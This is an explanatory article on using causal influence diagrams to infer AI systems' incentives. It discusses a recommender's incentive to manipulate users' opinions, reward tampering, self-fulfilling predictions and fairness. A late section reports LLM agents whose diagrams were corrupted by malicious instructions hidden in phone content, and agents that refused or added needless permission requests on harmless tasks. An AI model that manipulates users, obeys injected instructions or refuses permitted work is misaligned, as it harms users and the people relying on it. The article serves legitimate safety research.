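# Inferring what an AI system wants from its incentives, using causal influence diagrams

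## What a causal influence diagram is and what it says about an agent

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's choices, the quantity that measures the agent's success, and other relevant variables. Its arrows show which variables causally affect which, and what the agent knows when it chooses. Researchers in AI safety use these graphs to work out which variables a system trained on a given objective would benefit from observing, responding to or influencing. Much of this work uses only the arrows, without numerical values.

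Suppose a content recommender picks posts to show a user, and its developers train it to maximise clicks. They want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, without raising its click count by changing the user's opinions, for instance with polarising material that makes the user's clicks easier to predict. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses this case as a running example and concludes that the recommender may have a reason to change the user's opinions, because posts affect opinions, opinions affect clicks, and the system is trained to maximise clicks.

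That answer describes an incentive, which is different from the training objective and the system's goal. The *training objective* is the loss or reward that the training process uses to score and update the system, here clicks. An *incentive* is something that an optimal policy for that objective would observe, respond to or influence. It is a fact about the setup (the user, the posts, the scoring rule), so it would hold even if nobody had built the recommender yet. The *goal* is what the trained system pursues, which need not be clicks. Training might produce a system that pursues time spent on the page, because this correlated with clicks in the training data, or one with a collection of habits and no single aim. So a setup can contain an incentive to shift opinions that the recommender never acts on, perhaps because training never found posts that would shift them.

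The literature uses looser wording than this. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes maximising the sum of the utility variables as the "goal of the agent". This is harmless in the mathematics, where the agent maximises by definition, but it can mislead a reader who applies the result to a neural network.

### Causal models and interventions

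The diagrams rest on the *structural causal model* (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. An SCM has four parts:

- a set of endogenous variables, which are the ones the modeller wants to describe;
- a set of exogenous variables, one for each endogenous variable, standing for everything the model leaves out;
- a function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and its own exogenous variable;
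- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another.

All the randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables. Once their values are fixed, the functions determine every other variable, and the calculation always finishes because the arrows never form a cycle.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates the idea with a sprinkler $S$ and a lawn $H$. The sprinkler is on half the time. The lawn is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Someone who sees that the lawn is healthy should put the probability that the sprinkler is on at 0.9. If a gardener instead makes the lawn healthy by laying new turf, the probability stays at 0.5, because laying turf does not affect the sprinkler.

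Laying the turf is an *intervention*. The notation $do(X = x)$ means replacing the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaving every other function unchanged. It distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. For the lawn, $P(S = 1 \mid H = 1)$ is 0.9, while $P(S = 1 \mid do(H = 1))$ is 0.5.

The *potential response* $W_x$ is the value that a variable $W$ would take under $do(X = x)$ if the exogenous variables kept their actual values. We use it to answer questions about a particular case, such as whether a lawn that is healthy with its sprinkler on would have been healthy with the sprinkler off.

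Probabilities alone cannot answer that question. Suppose 90% of lawns are healthy when watered and unhealthy when dry, and the other 10% are the opposite. Then any lawn that is healthy with the sprinkler on would have been unhealthy with it off. Now suppose instead that 80% of lawns are healthy only when watered, 10% are always healthy and 10% are always unhealthy. In both cases, every experiment with the sprinkler would show 90% of lawns healthy with water and 10% without. But in the second case, one in nine of the lawns that are healthy with the sprinkler on would have been healthy anyway. The functions therefore contain information that no experiment on these two variables can provide. Carey makes the same point with a similar pair of models.

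Potential responses can also nest. In the recommender, let $D$ be the posts, $O$ the user's opinion and $U$ the clicks. $O_d$ is the opinion the user would hold after seeing some other posts $d$. The nested response $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks the posts actually shown would get if the user held that opinion. It isolates the part of the posts' effect on clicks that comes from changing the user's opinion.

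### Decisions, utilities and policies

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a directed graph with no cycles and three kinds of node. *Decision nodes*, usually drawn as rectangles, are the agent's choices. *Utility nodes*, drawn as diamonds or octagons, are the numerical quantities whose sum the agent maximises. *Structure nodes*, called chance nodes in older work, are all the other variables. An arrow into a structure or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which means the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Variables without such a link are hidden from the agent at that moment.

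The recommender's diagram has five nodes, with posts as the decision and clicks as the utility:

```
original opinions  →  model of opinions    →  posts
original opinions  →  influenced opinions  ←  posts
posts              →  clicks               ←  influenced opinions
```

The arrow from the model of opinions to the posts is the only information link, so the recommender has access only to an estimate of the user's opinions.

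To calculate anything, the modeller has to fill in the functions and the probabilities. The result is a *structural causal influence model* (SCIM, pronounced "skim"), which has everything an SCM has except a function for the decision. The agent supplies that function, called a *policy* and written $\pi$. It takes what the agent observes, plus an exogenous variable that lets the agent randomise, and returns a decision. Adding a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary SCM, so interventions and potential responses apply to it without new definitions. The policy's *expected utility* is the average of total utility over the exogenous variables in the completed model. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

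Carey turns the lawn example into a decision problem in this way. The sprinkler becomes the decision, and utility is 1 if the grass is healthy and 0 otherwise. Leaving the sprinkler on gives an expected utility of 0.9, leaving it off gives 0.1, and tossing a coin to decide gives 0.5.

Most results about incentives concern the graph rather than any one SCIM. A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one SCIM with that graph has it. If the graph does not admit an incentive, no choice of functions or probabilities will produce it. Showing that a graph does admit an incentive is a weaker result, because it doesn't establish whether the incentive exists in the case at hand or how strong it is.

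All of this depends on the arrows being causal throughout the diagram, as another small example of Carey's shows. The decision $D$ is 0 or 1, $W$ copies $D$, and utility is $W + D$. In a rival diagram, $W$ still copies $D$, but utility is $2D$ and no arrow runs from $W$ to utility. The two diagrams give the same probabilities and the same payoff under every policy. But if the first is the true one, half the payoff comes through $W$, and the rival diagram omits that path. If $W$ is the user's opinion, the omitted path is the one the recommender's developers are worried about.

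### Reading independence from the arrows

An agent has no use for a variable that adds no information about its utility to what the agent already knows. *d-separation* is a rule for detecting this from the graph. It checks whether the known variables block every path between two variables, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Whether a path is blocked depends on how the arrows meet at the nodes along it.

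In a **chain**, all the arrows point the same way. For example, a burglar sets off an alarm, and the alarm prompts the security company to call. The call is evidence of a burglar. But if the householder already knows that the alarm went off, the call adds no further evidence of a burglar, because knowing the middle variable, the alarm, blocks the path.

In a **fork**, one variable affects two others. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends a daily calorie intake based on a step count. Physical activity raises both the step count and the user's fitness, so the step count is a clue to fitness. Here too, knowing the middle variable blocks the path, so if the system could observe activity directly, the step count would provide no further information about fitness.

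In a **collider**, two arrows point into the same variable. Burglars and small earthquakes both set off the alarm but are otherwise unrelated, so the path between them starts out blocked. Learning that the alarm rang opens the path. If we then learn there was an earthquake, a burglary becomes less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Learning that the company called also opens the path, because the call is a descendant of the alarm.

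A set of variables $Z$ blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in $Z$, or a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in $Z$. $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$ if it blocks every path between them. If it does, $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ in every model with that graph. If some path is unblocked, they are dependent given $Z$ in at least one such model, and Carey cites a 1995 result by Christopher Meek that they are dependent in almost all of them.

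### From decision aid to prediction

Influence diagrams were first developed to help people make decisions. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date their first use to 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf meant to measure the value of information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional decision tree, so the analysts wanted smaller trees that needed fewer probability estimates. They found that the diagrams also helped people communicate. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of a 1984 paper, present the diagram as a formal description that computers can process and people without technical training can understand. Ross Shachter, who published a paper on evaluating influence diagrams in 1986, went on to work on algorithms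 that use a diagram's structure to find optimal policies.

These diagrams were only partly causal because they specified the effects of a decision but not the effects of intervening on any other variable. The statistician Philip Dawid removed this limitation in 2002 with work that included a "functional influence diagram", which Everitt and colleagues later formalised and renamed the SCIM.

However, Dawid objected in the same 2002 paper that deterministic functions force a modeller to specify relationships they may know nothing about, and that this arbitrary choice can change the answer to a counterfactual question, as it did with the two kinds of lawn. Dawid (2014) still preferred an approach to causality without potential responses or deterministic functions. The objection matters when someone wants to measure how strong an incentive is, because that requires potential responses that experiments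 may be unable to determine. It matters less for a conclusion drawn from the graph alone, which does not depend on which functions the modeller chose.

Earlier analysts had used influence diagrams to find observations that a decision maker could safely ignore, mainly to speed up the search for a good policy. From 2019, Everitt and his co-authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, drew diagrams of the decision problems that machine learning systems face to work out what those problems implied about the systems' behaviour. A few cognitive scientists had already modelled people's choices this way, but the method suits trained systems better because their developers write down an explicit objective, whereas a utility function only loosely approximates what a person wants.

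Inferring an agent's behaviour from its incentives requires assuming that the agent is close to optimal for the stated utility. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues call this a "perfect rationality assumption" and concede that it is "almost always unrealistic". They defend it by arguing that rational behaviour is the limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals, and claim only that its behaviour can be predicted imperfectly. For example, one can expect a decent chess program to take its opponent's queen when it gets the chance, without reading the program's code.

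For the recommender, the assumption is that the system is skilful enough to find posts that shift opinions in ways that lead to more clicks, and that its goal is to get clicks. The appeal to increasing intelligence supports only the claim about skill, because a more capable recommender with a different goal will get better at pursuing that goal instead.

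## Drawing the diagram of a training setup

Suppose the recommender's developers decide that clicks are a poor measure of whether posts suit a user. They ask people to rate the posts they see, train a *reward model* to predict the ratings, and use *reinforcement learning* to train the recommender to maximise the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to get more of them. To find the new recommender's incentives, we have to draw its diagram, and how we draw it can change which incentives we find.

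Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew diagrams of about a dozen training setups, including this one. They divide time into steps. At step $i$ the environment is in state $S_i$, the agent takes action $A_i$, and the reward is $R_i$. For the recommender, the state is the user's opinions and reading history, and the action is the post it shows. People give feedback $F_i$, which depends on preferences $\Theta^H$ that the recommender cannot observe:

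$$F_i = G(S_1, A_1, \ldots, S_i, A_i;\ \Theta^H)$$

$$R_i = M(S_i \mid F_1, \ldots, F_{i-1})$$

Here $G$ is the process by which people produce ratings, and $M$ is the reward model after training on all the ratings so far. The arrows for the first step and the reward that follows it are:

```
state 1                         →  action 1    (information link)
state 1, action 1               →  state 2
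state 1, action 1, preferences  →  feedback 1
state 2, feedback 1             →  reward 2
```

Later steps repeat the pattern. The first post can affect the second reward by changing the user and by changing the ratings the reward model learns from. So the recommender may have an incentive to show posts that people tend to overrate, because the reward model would then score similar posts too highly.

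### The decision and the utility

Most results on reading incentives from a graph apply to diagrams with one decision, but a recommender makes thousands. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe two ways to handle this.

The modeller can analyse one action and hold the policy for all the others fixed, which ties each incentive to a particular action. However, most definitions of incentives depend on what would happen if the agent could observe or control something more. Its other actions would usually change too. If the recommender learned the user's mood before choosing the first post, it would probably also choose a different second post.

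Alternatively, the modeller can treat the whole policy as one decision. The actions then become ordinary nodes, and the arrows from states to actions become ordinary causal arrows. This allows every action to adapt, but the diagram no longer shows which action an incentive belongs to, and the approach works only if there is a single agent. It is more natural for asking what is rewarded in training, since training adjusts the policy as a whole.

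The utility should be whatever training maximises. For the recommender, that is the reward model's score, even though the developers care about the user's satisfaction. The developers also have to decide how many steps to count. If the utility is the total reward, the first round of feedback affects every later reward, so many paths run through it. If training maximises only the next reward, most of those paths disappear. But the path from action 1 through feedback 1 to reward 2 remains, because the reward model learns from the first rating before it scores the second state. To remove that path too, the developers could update the reward model less often.

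### What the agent observes

In the diagram above, the recommender observes only the current state. That is enough if it already knows how users react to posts and how the reward model scores them. If it doesn't, Everitt and colleagues add nodes for the unknown parameters and information links from past states and rewards, which are evidence about those parameters. If the agent sees only part of the state, they add observation nodes and remove the information links from the states. A real recommender sees clicks and reading times rather than opinions, so its diagram needs observation nodes.

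Information links show only which variables' values the agent knows in the case at hand. The diagram also assumes that the agent "knows" the setup as a whole, either because its developers designed it for that setup or because earlier training prepared it.

### Which nodes and arrows to include

The graph should have a directed path from $X$ to $Y$ exactly when an outside intervention on $X$ could change $Y$. If two variables are dependent in the data given some others, those others should not d-separate them in the graph.

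These rules still leave the modeller free to split or merge nodes. For example, a program calculates the reward, and a capable agent might be able to alter that program. The modeller could include the program in the state or give it its own node, and both diagrams can be accurate. But if the program is part of the state, the diagram does not distinguish an incentive to influence the state by doing the task from an incentive to influence it by tampering with the reward.

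A diagram can leave out some nodes. The one above has no node for the reward model, because the feedback determines what that model learns. It must include the preferences, because they are a common cause of all the ratings. Without them, the graph would not explain why ratings that do not influence each other are correlated.

Two proposals that sound alike can have diagrams that differ by only a few arrows. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a human and an agent jointly maximise a reward that only the human knows, and the agent learns about it by watching the human act. Human preferences determine this reward directly, whereas with a reward model they affect the reward only through feedback, which the agent can influence.

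### Training or deployment

A system's answers may have effects in use that they did not have in training. Suppose developers train a model to predict share prices from historical data. Its predictions cannot change those prices, so the training diagram has no arrow from prediction to price. Once traders rely on the model, a forecast that a company will be worthless could help bankrupt that company. Everitt and colleagues argue that the model will keep acting as if its answers had no effect, because that was true in training. If the developers instead train it on prices recorded after traders have acted on its forecasts, the training diagram needs an arrow from prediction to price, and the model has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

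The diagram should therefore show the process that produced the rewards. If the recommender's developers collect all the ratings before they start training it, the posts it recommends cannot affect the feedback, so the diagram should have no arrow from action to feedback. If they later retrain the reward model on ratings from real use, the diagram should include that arrow again.

After deployment there may be no reward, and Everitt and colleagues accept that the agent's utility is then "a kind of fiction". They defend using it by arguing that a policy with frozen parameters still acts as if it were maximising its training reward. That is an assumption about what the system learned, and it can be wrong.

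### Why the arrows must be causal

In the earlier example where $W$ copies $D$, the utilities $U = W + D$ and $U = 2D$ gave the same data under every policy, but their diagrams imply different incentives. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on $W$ if the agent's decision can change its utility by way of $W$. The optimal decision is $D = 1$, which gives a utility of 2 in both cases. Suppose $D$ stays at 1 but $W$ takes the value it would have had under $D = 0$. If $U = W + D$, utility falls to 1, so there is an instrumental control incentive on $W$. If $U = 2D$, utility stays at 2, so there is no such incentive.

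Watching the agent would never settle which diagram is right, however much data we collected, but one experiment that set $W$ directly would. *Agent Incentives* points out that older, weaker definitions of a causal influence diagram accept both graphs. The paper needs the stronger definition for every incentive it studies except the value of information, which depends only on probabilities. It also notes that developers often know the arrows because they designed the agent and its objective. That helps with the path from ratings to reward, but it doesn't tell them how posts affect opinions.

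Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) proved in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that a related task, designing incentives that lead people to improve rather than game a score, requires causal knowledge. They consider a software company that scores job applicants partly on their open-source contributions, which leads applicants to contribute more. This encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute more. The correlation between skill and contributions can be the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

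In the "good incentives problem", a designer knows the joint distribution of people's features and true quality, and how hard it is for people to change each feature. The designer must find a scoring rule that raises average quality once people respond to it, or report that no such rule exists. A procedure that always solves this problem could also find the directions of the arrows in a causal graph when we know only which variables are linked. For each linked pair $X$ and $Y$, we run the procedure on the problem of raising $Y$ when people can change only $X$. The arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$ if the procedure finds a rule, and from $Y$ to $X$ if it reports that none exists.

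One call per link is therefore enough to find the direction of every arrow, which generally can't be determined from observational data. The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause would raise the average of the effect. This assumption fails if, for example, the cause affects only how spread out the effect is.

Miller and colleagues stress that this means anyone who solves the problem has done causal modelling along the way, not that the problem is computationally hard. Everitt and colleagues cite the theorem to argue that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without a causal model. Their claim goes further than the theorem, which concerns designing incentives for people, and they list extending it to other incentives as future work. The example with $W$ shows more directly that inferring instrumental control incentives requires a causal model.

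### Testing which nodes are decisions

So far the modeller has declared which nodes are decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

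Each variable is given a *mechanism node*, which represents how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is its policy. The next step is to look for mechanisms that adapt when others change.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If the experimenters swap the probabilities so that the cheese is usually on the left, going right works only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. Its policy also adapts if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

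The full procedure has three parts:

1. Hold all the other mechanisms fixed, change one, and see whether the mechanism of interest changes. If it does, draw an arrow between the two.
2. Cut the effects of the first variable on everything downstream and repeat the test. The mouse stops caring about the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. It still cares about where the cheese is, because getting the cheese is valuable to it in itself.
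3. Cut the effects of the variable that adapted. If it stops adapting, it was adapting because of its consequences. The mouse has no reason to change its policy if its choice no longer affects where it goes.

If the response remains after the cut in step 2 but disappears after the cut in step 3, the variable that adapts is a decision and the variable it responds to is a utility. In the mouse example, this correctly identifies the choice of direction as the decision and getting the cheese as the utility.

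Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and must not switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable any deterministic function of its parents, and the agents must be able to learn about the change. A trained system usually has to be retrained after each change, which is feasible in a small simulation, but for a large model the test will often have to be a thought experiment.

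The need for retraining also affects what counts as the agent. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. By this definition, the thermostat is an agent only together with its design process. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system together with its training process is an agent, but the frozen policy generally is not. A frozen language model might still count as an agent if it changed its behaviour when told that its actions had different consequences.

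Mechanism nodes can also show dependencies that an ordinary diagram leaves out. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the content recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Their graph has no path from posts through changed opinions to predicted clicks, so it implies no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers would commonly train the click predictor on past user data. If posts changed users' opinions differently, that data would differ, and so would the predictor and the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to how its posts influence people, which the graph appears to rule out.

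Everitt and colleagues warned that the predictor must not include the effects of changed opinions, but the graph is the same whether or not the predictor includes them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanisms except those of decisions adapt to other mechanisms.

### Actor and critic

An *actor-critic* reinforcement learning system has two learning components. The critic estimates the reward each action would bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. The action changes the state, which determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's utility as the critic's estimate for the chosen action, $Y = Q(A)$, and the critic's utility as the negative squared error of that estimate, $-(R - Y)^2$.

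A modeller might treat the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the environment. Kenton and colleagues credit the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with raising this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis. In that graph, neither the state nor the reward is on a directed path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the analysis finds no instrumental control incentive on either. Yet the system as a whole chooses actions that steer the state towards higher reward.

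The mechanism test finds two decisions with different utilities, so the correct graph has two agents. It also explains how the steering happens. If the state starts responding differently to actions, the critic adapts its estimates because its accuracy depends on the reward, and the actor then follows the new estimates. If the critic's estimates stayed fixed, the actor would have no reason to change its policy. The single-agent criterion misses the steering even when applied to the actor, because the actor's utility depends on its action and the critic's estimates, not on the resulting state.

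One solution is to draw a less detailed diagram that merges the actor and critic into one agent, which chooses actions to maximise reward. The graph then has a path from action through state to reward, and the expected incentives appear. This diagram is also accurate, and it is better suited to asking what the whole system will try to influence. Analysing the two-agent graph would require a definition of incentives that covers the joint influence of both agents.

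### Software and diagrams drawn by language models

PyCID is an open-source Python library for building CIDs. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends CIDs with economics in mind, and a newer project, scikit-agent, implements this extension. The extension adds limits on decisions, so that a consumer, for example, can't spend more than they have. It also lets modellers leave some inputs unspecified, join small models into larger ones, and repeat a model over time. The published framework covers one agent and leaves multi-agent models for later.

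*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has language models draw the diagrams. A model is given its task and a list of available actions, and it builds a CID by calling functions based on PyCID. A checker looks for structural errors such as cycles and disconnected parts. The diagram is then added to the model's prompt as text, with instructions to consider the consequences before acting. The model can revise the diagram after each step. The method is meant to help an agent foresee harm, rather than to help an analyst work out what training has given the agent a reason to do.

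The experiments covered four models from 2024 and three sets of tasks: operating a phone, running code, and carrying out requests with simulated tools. With the diagrams, GPT-4o refused 47% of the 4,050 code tasks, all of which were risky, compared with 31% with an existing safety prompt and 18% with a basic prompt. On high-risk phone tasks, its refusal rate was 54 percentage points higher with the diagrams than with the existing safety prompt. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action, and some models completed fewer harmless tasks, partly because they asked for permission before reading messages.

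These results show that the method makes models more cautious, but they are weak evidence that the diagrams are correct. Hahm and colleagues measured refusals and task success but did not check the arrows against the true causal structure. The instructions for drawing a diagram also asked for safety outcomes such as illegality and cybercrime, so part of the gain may have come from listing the risks.

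The first diagram was often incomplete. In one phone task, the user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the conversation turned out to be about planning a theft. The initial diagram did not include that risk, and the agent refused only after revising it. GPT-4o refused 80% of the high-risk phone tasks with revisions and 37% without them. Revision could also make a diagram worse. Two of the models added incorrect nodes after reading malicious instructions hidden in the phone's content. A structural check, such as one for cycles, cannot catch these mistakes because an inaccurate diagram can still pass it.

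Leaving out a real causal arrow is particularly risky, because a graph can rule out an incentive only for systems that have no arrows beyond those drawn. Someone who drew the original recommender without the arrow from posts to opinions would conclude that it had no incentive to change the user's opinions. An unnecessary arrow between ordinary variables does less harm. A function can ignore one of its inputs, so every model with the smaller graph is also a model with the larger one. Adding the arrow can therefore suggest an incentive that doesn't exist, but it cannot hide a real one.

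This does not hold for information links. In the earlier calorie recommender example, the step count is useful because the system cannot observe physical activity directly. If the modeller wrongly adds a link from activity to the decision, the diagram shows no reason for the system to use the step count.

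## Finding what the agent needs to know and will respond to

With a finished diagram, we can work out which variables an optimal policy would use and which changes in the world would alter its decision. *Agent Incentives* illustrates this with a university that trains a model to predict applicants' grades and uses the predictions to decide whom to admit. The university wants accurate predictions but does not want the model to treat applicants differently because of race or gender.

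In this example, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grade at university. Gender has no effect on either. The predictor sees an applicant's school and gender but not their race. Leaving out a node for the quality of a student's education, the diagram is:

```
race                    →  high school
high school             →  grade
high school, gender     →  predicted grade   (information links)
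grade, predicted grade  →  accuracy
```

The predicted grade is the decision. Accuracy is the utility, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### Material observations and the value of information

An observation is *material* if removing its information link would lower the best expected utility the agent can attain. Suppose half the students attend the better of two schools, where 80% get a good grade, compared with 30% at the other. A predictor given each student's school should predict a good grade for students from the better school and a poor one for the rest. Its predictions will be correct for 80% of the first group and 70% of the second, or 75% overall. Without the school, the best it can do is predict a good grade for everyone, which is correct 55% of the time. The school is therefore material, but gender is not, because a predictor given only the school still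 reaches 75%.

The *value of information* extends this idea to variables the agent doesn't observe. We add an information link from the variable to the decision and calculate how much the maximum expected utility rises. If the predictor could observe the grade in advance, its accuracy would rise from 75% to 100%, so the grade has a value of information of 25 percentage points. Race has none because, given the school, it provides no further information about the grade.

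The comparison assumes that the agent adapts its policy to what it can see. To measure the value of an input in practice, developers would have to train the predictor once with the input and once without. For a single agent, the value is never negative, since the agent can ignore an observation. The value can be negative when there are other agents. Everitt and colleagues point out in their work for the Causal Incentives Working Group that an adversary who knows the agent is better informed may behave more cautiously, which can leave the agent worse off.

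The definition also excludes variables downstream of the decision, because an information link from one of them would create a cycle. The content recommender, for example, can't see how a post has changed the user's opinions before it chooses the post.

### Reading the answer from the graph

We can often find out whether an observation could be material without any numbers:

1. For each observation, check whether it is d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the other observations.
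2. Delete the information link of every observation that is. The result is called the *minimal reduction* of the graph.
3. To find out whether the decision would respond to a variable, look for a directed path from that variable to the decision in the minimal reduction.

To test a variable the agent doesn't observe for value of information, we add its information link and apply the first step to it.

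In the grade predictor, one path from gender to accuracy runs through the predicted grade. Knowing the prediction blocks this path because the prediction is the middle of a chain. A second path runs from gender into the predicted grade, back to the high school, and on through the grade to accuracy. The prediction is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path at that point, but knowing the high school blocks the path there. We can therefore delete gender's information link. We keep the high school's link because the predictor observes nothing between the high school and accuracy on the path through the grade.

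The graph test can safely delete several links at once because it deletes a link only if the observation is useless in every model with that graph. Suppose a doctor has two identical copies of a test result. Either copy is immaterial because the other would do, but losing both would matter. The test would keep both links, because the models with that graph include some in which the two results differ.

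### Response incentives

The third step tests for a *response incentive*. A policy responds to a variable $X$ if, for some value $x$ and some setting of the exogenous variables, the intervention $do(X = x)$ would change the decision. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$. The policy stays fixed during the intervention, so the decision can change only if the agent's observations change.

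The grade predictor never observes race, but it has a response incentive on race because the minimal reduction still contains the path from race through high school to predicted grade. Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size, and 70% of the first attend the better school, compared with 30% of the second. The optimal predictor then predicts a good grade for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second.

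Race therefore has a response incentive but no value of information. The student's actual grade has value of information, because the predictor would benefit from seeing it. It has no response incentive, because no path leads from the grade to the prediction, so the prediction cannot respond to it.

The 2019 work on incentives used the value of information to describe what an agent would pay attention to, under the name "observation incentive". Carey and colleagues introduced response incentives in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* because observation incentives included information that an agent could not obtain. A pilot whose altitude sensors were broken beyond repair would still have an observation incentive on altitude, even though altitude could no longer affect what the pilot did.

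Response incentives also depend on the direction of the arrows in a way that the value of information does not. If the arrow ran from high school to race instead, the diagram could fit the same data, and race would still have no value of information. But there would be no path from race to the prediction, so there would be no response incentive either.

A response incentive can be desirable. The developers of the content recommender want it to respond to the user's original opinions, and its diagram allows this because those opinions affect the model of user opinions that the recommender receives. Similarly, a system should respond to a command to shut down.

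### Soundness and completeness

Everitt and colleagues prove that these tests are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. A test is *sound* if, when it rules out an incentive for a graph, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is *complete* if, when it doesn't rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. Therefore, no test based on the graph alone can correctly rule out more incentives than these do.

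To show soundness, we replace an optimal grade predictor that uses gender with one that treats every applicant as a woman. Once we know the school and the prediction, accuracy does not depend on gender. So the best prediction for women from a given school is also the best one for men from that school. The new predictor is just as accurate and does not use gender.

Completeness is harder to prove. If an observation is not d-separated from utility, then utility depends on it in some model. But the agent may not be able to use this dependence. An observation might reveal a bonus that the agent will receive whatever it does, or it might affect how variable utility is without changing its average. The observation would not improve the best decision in either case. Nielsen and Jensen published a proof in 1999 that overlooked this gap.

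Everitt and colleagues build a model in which the observation is material. The construction is simple if the path from the observation to utility has no colliders. A coin toss determines both the observation and the right answer, and the agent gets a utility of 1 for naming the right answer. The agent always succeeds if it sees the observation and succeeds half the time if it doesn't.

If the path contains a collider, the construction works like a code. Suppose two coins are tossed. The agent sees the first coin and is told whether the two match, then must name the second coin. With both observations it can work out the answer, but with only one it has to guess. Seeing the first coin is therefore worth 0.5, even though that coin has no effect on the second. Longer paths use the same principle with more coins.

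A similar construction proves completeness for response incentives. If an intervention on $X$ erases part of the code, the agent can no longer recover the answer, so its decision must change in at least some cases under any optimal policy.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed *counterfactual fairness* in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute such as race if changing a person's race would not have changed the probabilities of the decisions about them. Formally, for every decision $d$, all observed values $o$ and every pair of races $a$ and $a'$:

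$$P(D_{a'} = d \mid o, a) = P(D = d \mid o, a)$$

Here $D_{a'}$ is the decision the policy would have made if the person's race had been $a'$. The 40-point gap is a difference in how often the predictor favours each group. Counterfactual fairness depends instead on what would have happened to the same applicant if their race had been different.

In the example, changing an applicant's race changes the prediction exactly when it changes which school they attend. The percentages imply that this is true of at least 40% of applicants, and possibly all of them. The predictor is unfair by this definition whatever the exact share is.

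Everitt and colleagues prove that there is a response incentive on an attribute if and only if every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it. An earlier graphical test by Kusner and colleagues shows only whether unfairness is possible, by checking for a directed path from the attribute to the decision. Race and gender both have such a path in the grade predictor. The minimal reduction shows that the best accuracy requires unfairness only with respect to race.

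A predictor can be unfair even without such an incentive. Suppose exactly half the students at one school got good grades. Both predictions would then be equally accurate for that school, and a predictor could use gender to choose between them without losing accuracy. The theorem guarantees only that some optimal policy would not do this.

The university could remove the response incentive on race by hiding the high school from the predictor. With the percentages above, accuracy would fall from 75% to 55%. Race would also gain value of information, because none of the predictor's other inputs would indicate the quality of a student's education. In the first racial group 65% of students get good grades, compared with 45% in the second, so a predictor given an applicant's race could reach 60% accuracy.

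If race leaked in through another input, such as a postcode that revealed it exactly, the most accurate predictor would give a good grade to everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The gap between the groups would then be 100 points, compared with 40 when the predictor could see the school.

The tests don't show when a system is using one variable as a *proxy* for another. In the original setup, the school is useful because it affects grades, while the postcode is useful only because it reveals race, but both create a path from race to the prediction. Everitt and colleagues at the Causal Incentives Working Group consider a formal account of proxies an open problem.

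### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, its policy contains a rule for each one. To calculate a variable's value of information for one decision, we compare the best complete policy with the information link to the best one without it, so the rules for the other decisions can change too.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gave the first complete graphical test for this case. The test applies to agents with *sufficient recall*, meaning that we can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules the agent used for earlier ones. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done meets this condition. So does a noughts-and-crosses player with no memory, because the board shows everything that matters for the next move.

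To check the condition on the graph, we give each decision an extra parent that represents its rule. The condition holds if we can order the decisions so that, for each decision, the rules for earlier decisions are d-separated from the utilities downstream of that decision, given the decision and its observations.

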